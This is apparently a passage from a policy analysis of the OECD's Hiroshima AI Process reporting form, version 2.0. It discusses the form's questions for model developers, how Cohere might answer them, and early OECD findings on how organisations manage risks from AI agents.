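The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups, under the same seven themes. Respondents first say whether they are model developers, application developers, deployers or a combination. A label on each question shows which roles it suits. The question on sources of training data, for example, is mainly for model developers. The labels should help with the first-round complaint that many questions suited some participants poorly.

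The tick boxes partly address the Brookings study's criticism that the reports were hard to compare. Internal and independent red teaming now have separate boxes, so readers can see which a company claims to do. But a tick does not show how often the company tests, which models it tests or what it finds. Companies can name their tools and metrics on the form, but they don't have to give results.

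Version 2.0 does little to separate current practices from plans. Respondents can say that a mechanism for telling users they are dealing with AI is planned or in testing, and they can tick "not currently implemented" for controls for AI agents. Most other questions have no such option.

The largest gap is the lack of outside verification. The OECD still publishes reports without checking them. The Brookings study proposed that the form show which answers an independent party has audited, but the form has no place for this.

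### The questions for a model developer

On the main topics, the form combines boxes and written answers as follows:

| Topic | Boxes | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Whether dangerous capabilities trigger extra safeguards | How the company decides that a severe risk is unreasonable |
| Red teaming | Internal or independent, and whether national AI safety institutes take part | No separate answer, but the one on releases can cover outside tests |
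| Release decisions | None | Who decides, on what evidence, and with what approvals and safeguards |
| Incidents | Whether the company receives or shares reports, and with whom | How it uses reports, what it shares and how it keeps records |
| Security | Controls, including those for model weights and insider threats | The main measures, and which ones protect especially sensitive assets |
| Governance | Which bodies take part, such as the board or a committee | Who advises, who decides, who is accountable, and how often policies are up for review |
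| Marking AI content | Visible labels, hidden signals or industry standards | How the marking works |

The question on thresholds matters most for Cohere, whose February 2025 document sets none for severe risks. In the first round, a company could answer the closest equivalent question just by classifying its risks. Version 2.0 has a separate, required question on thresholds, with a note that mentions the Seoul commitments. However, a company without formal thresholds may describe its decision criteria instead, and examples of intolerable situations are optional. Cohere could therefore answer in full without changing its position, by describing its rule against significant regressions. Its report would mark a change if it named a level of risk at which Cohere would withhold a model.

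Cohere could answer the question on release decisions largely from the 2025 document, which gives the Chief Scientist the final decision. Full answers on governance and incidents would add more new information, because the document has gaps in both areas.

On security, respondents can name the team or role that oversees secure testing. Cohere has appointed Jaya Baloo as its first chief information security officer. She would be a natural choice, but her appointment alone does not show who oversees the tests.

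On 31 July 2026, Cohere (2026) announced that it had signed the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which commits it to marking such content appropriately. Its 2025 document does not mention labels or watermarks, so this is a new commitment. A description of the marks Cohere uses and the products that have them would be evidence that it has put the commitment into practice.

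### The OECD's early findings

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026, draws on the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September, including Cohere's. The OECD will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027 in a longer analysis, and Cohere's met that deadline.

A follow-up on 1 December, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, covers AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some autonomy. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy them:

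| What the 26 organisations report | Number |
|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 |
| How their risk management covers agents over a system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessments of the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach | 8 |

Counts like these would have been harder to produce from the first round's open answers, which is a point in favour of the new format. The drop from 20 to 8 may mean that fewer companies assess the whole system, or only that fewer wrote about it. The totals do not show which group Cohere is in, but the questions are relevant to it because its North platform includes agents.

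The boxes on agents are also quite broad. A single box for human oversight covers both requiring approval for sensitive actions and being able to interrupt an agent. A company whose agent sends emails could tick it if an employee approves every message, or if employees can only stop the agent after it starts sending. Readers would need a written explanation to know which applies, and the form does not require one for that box.
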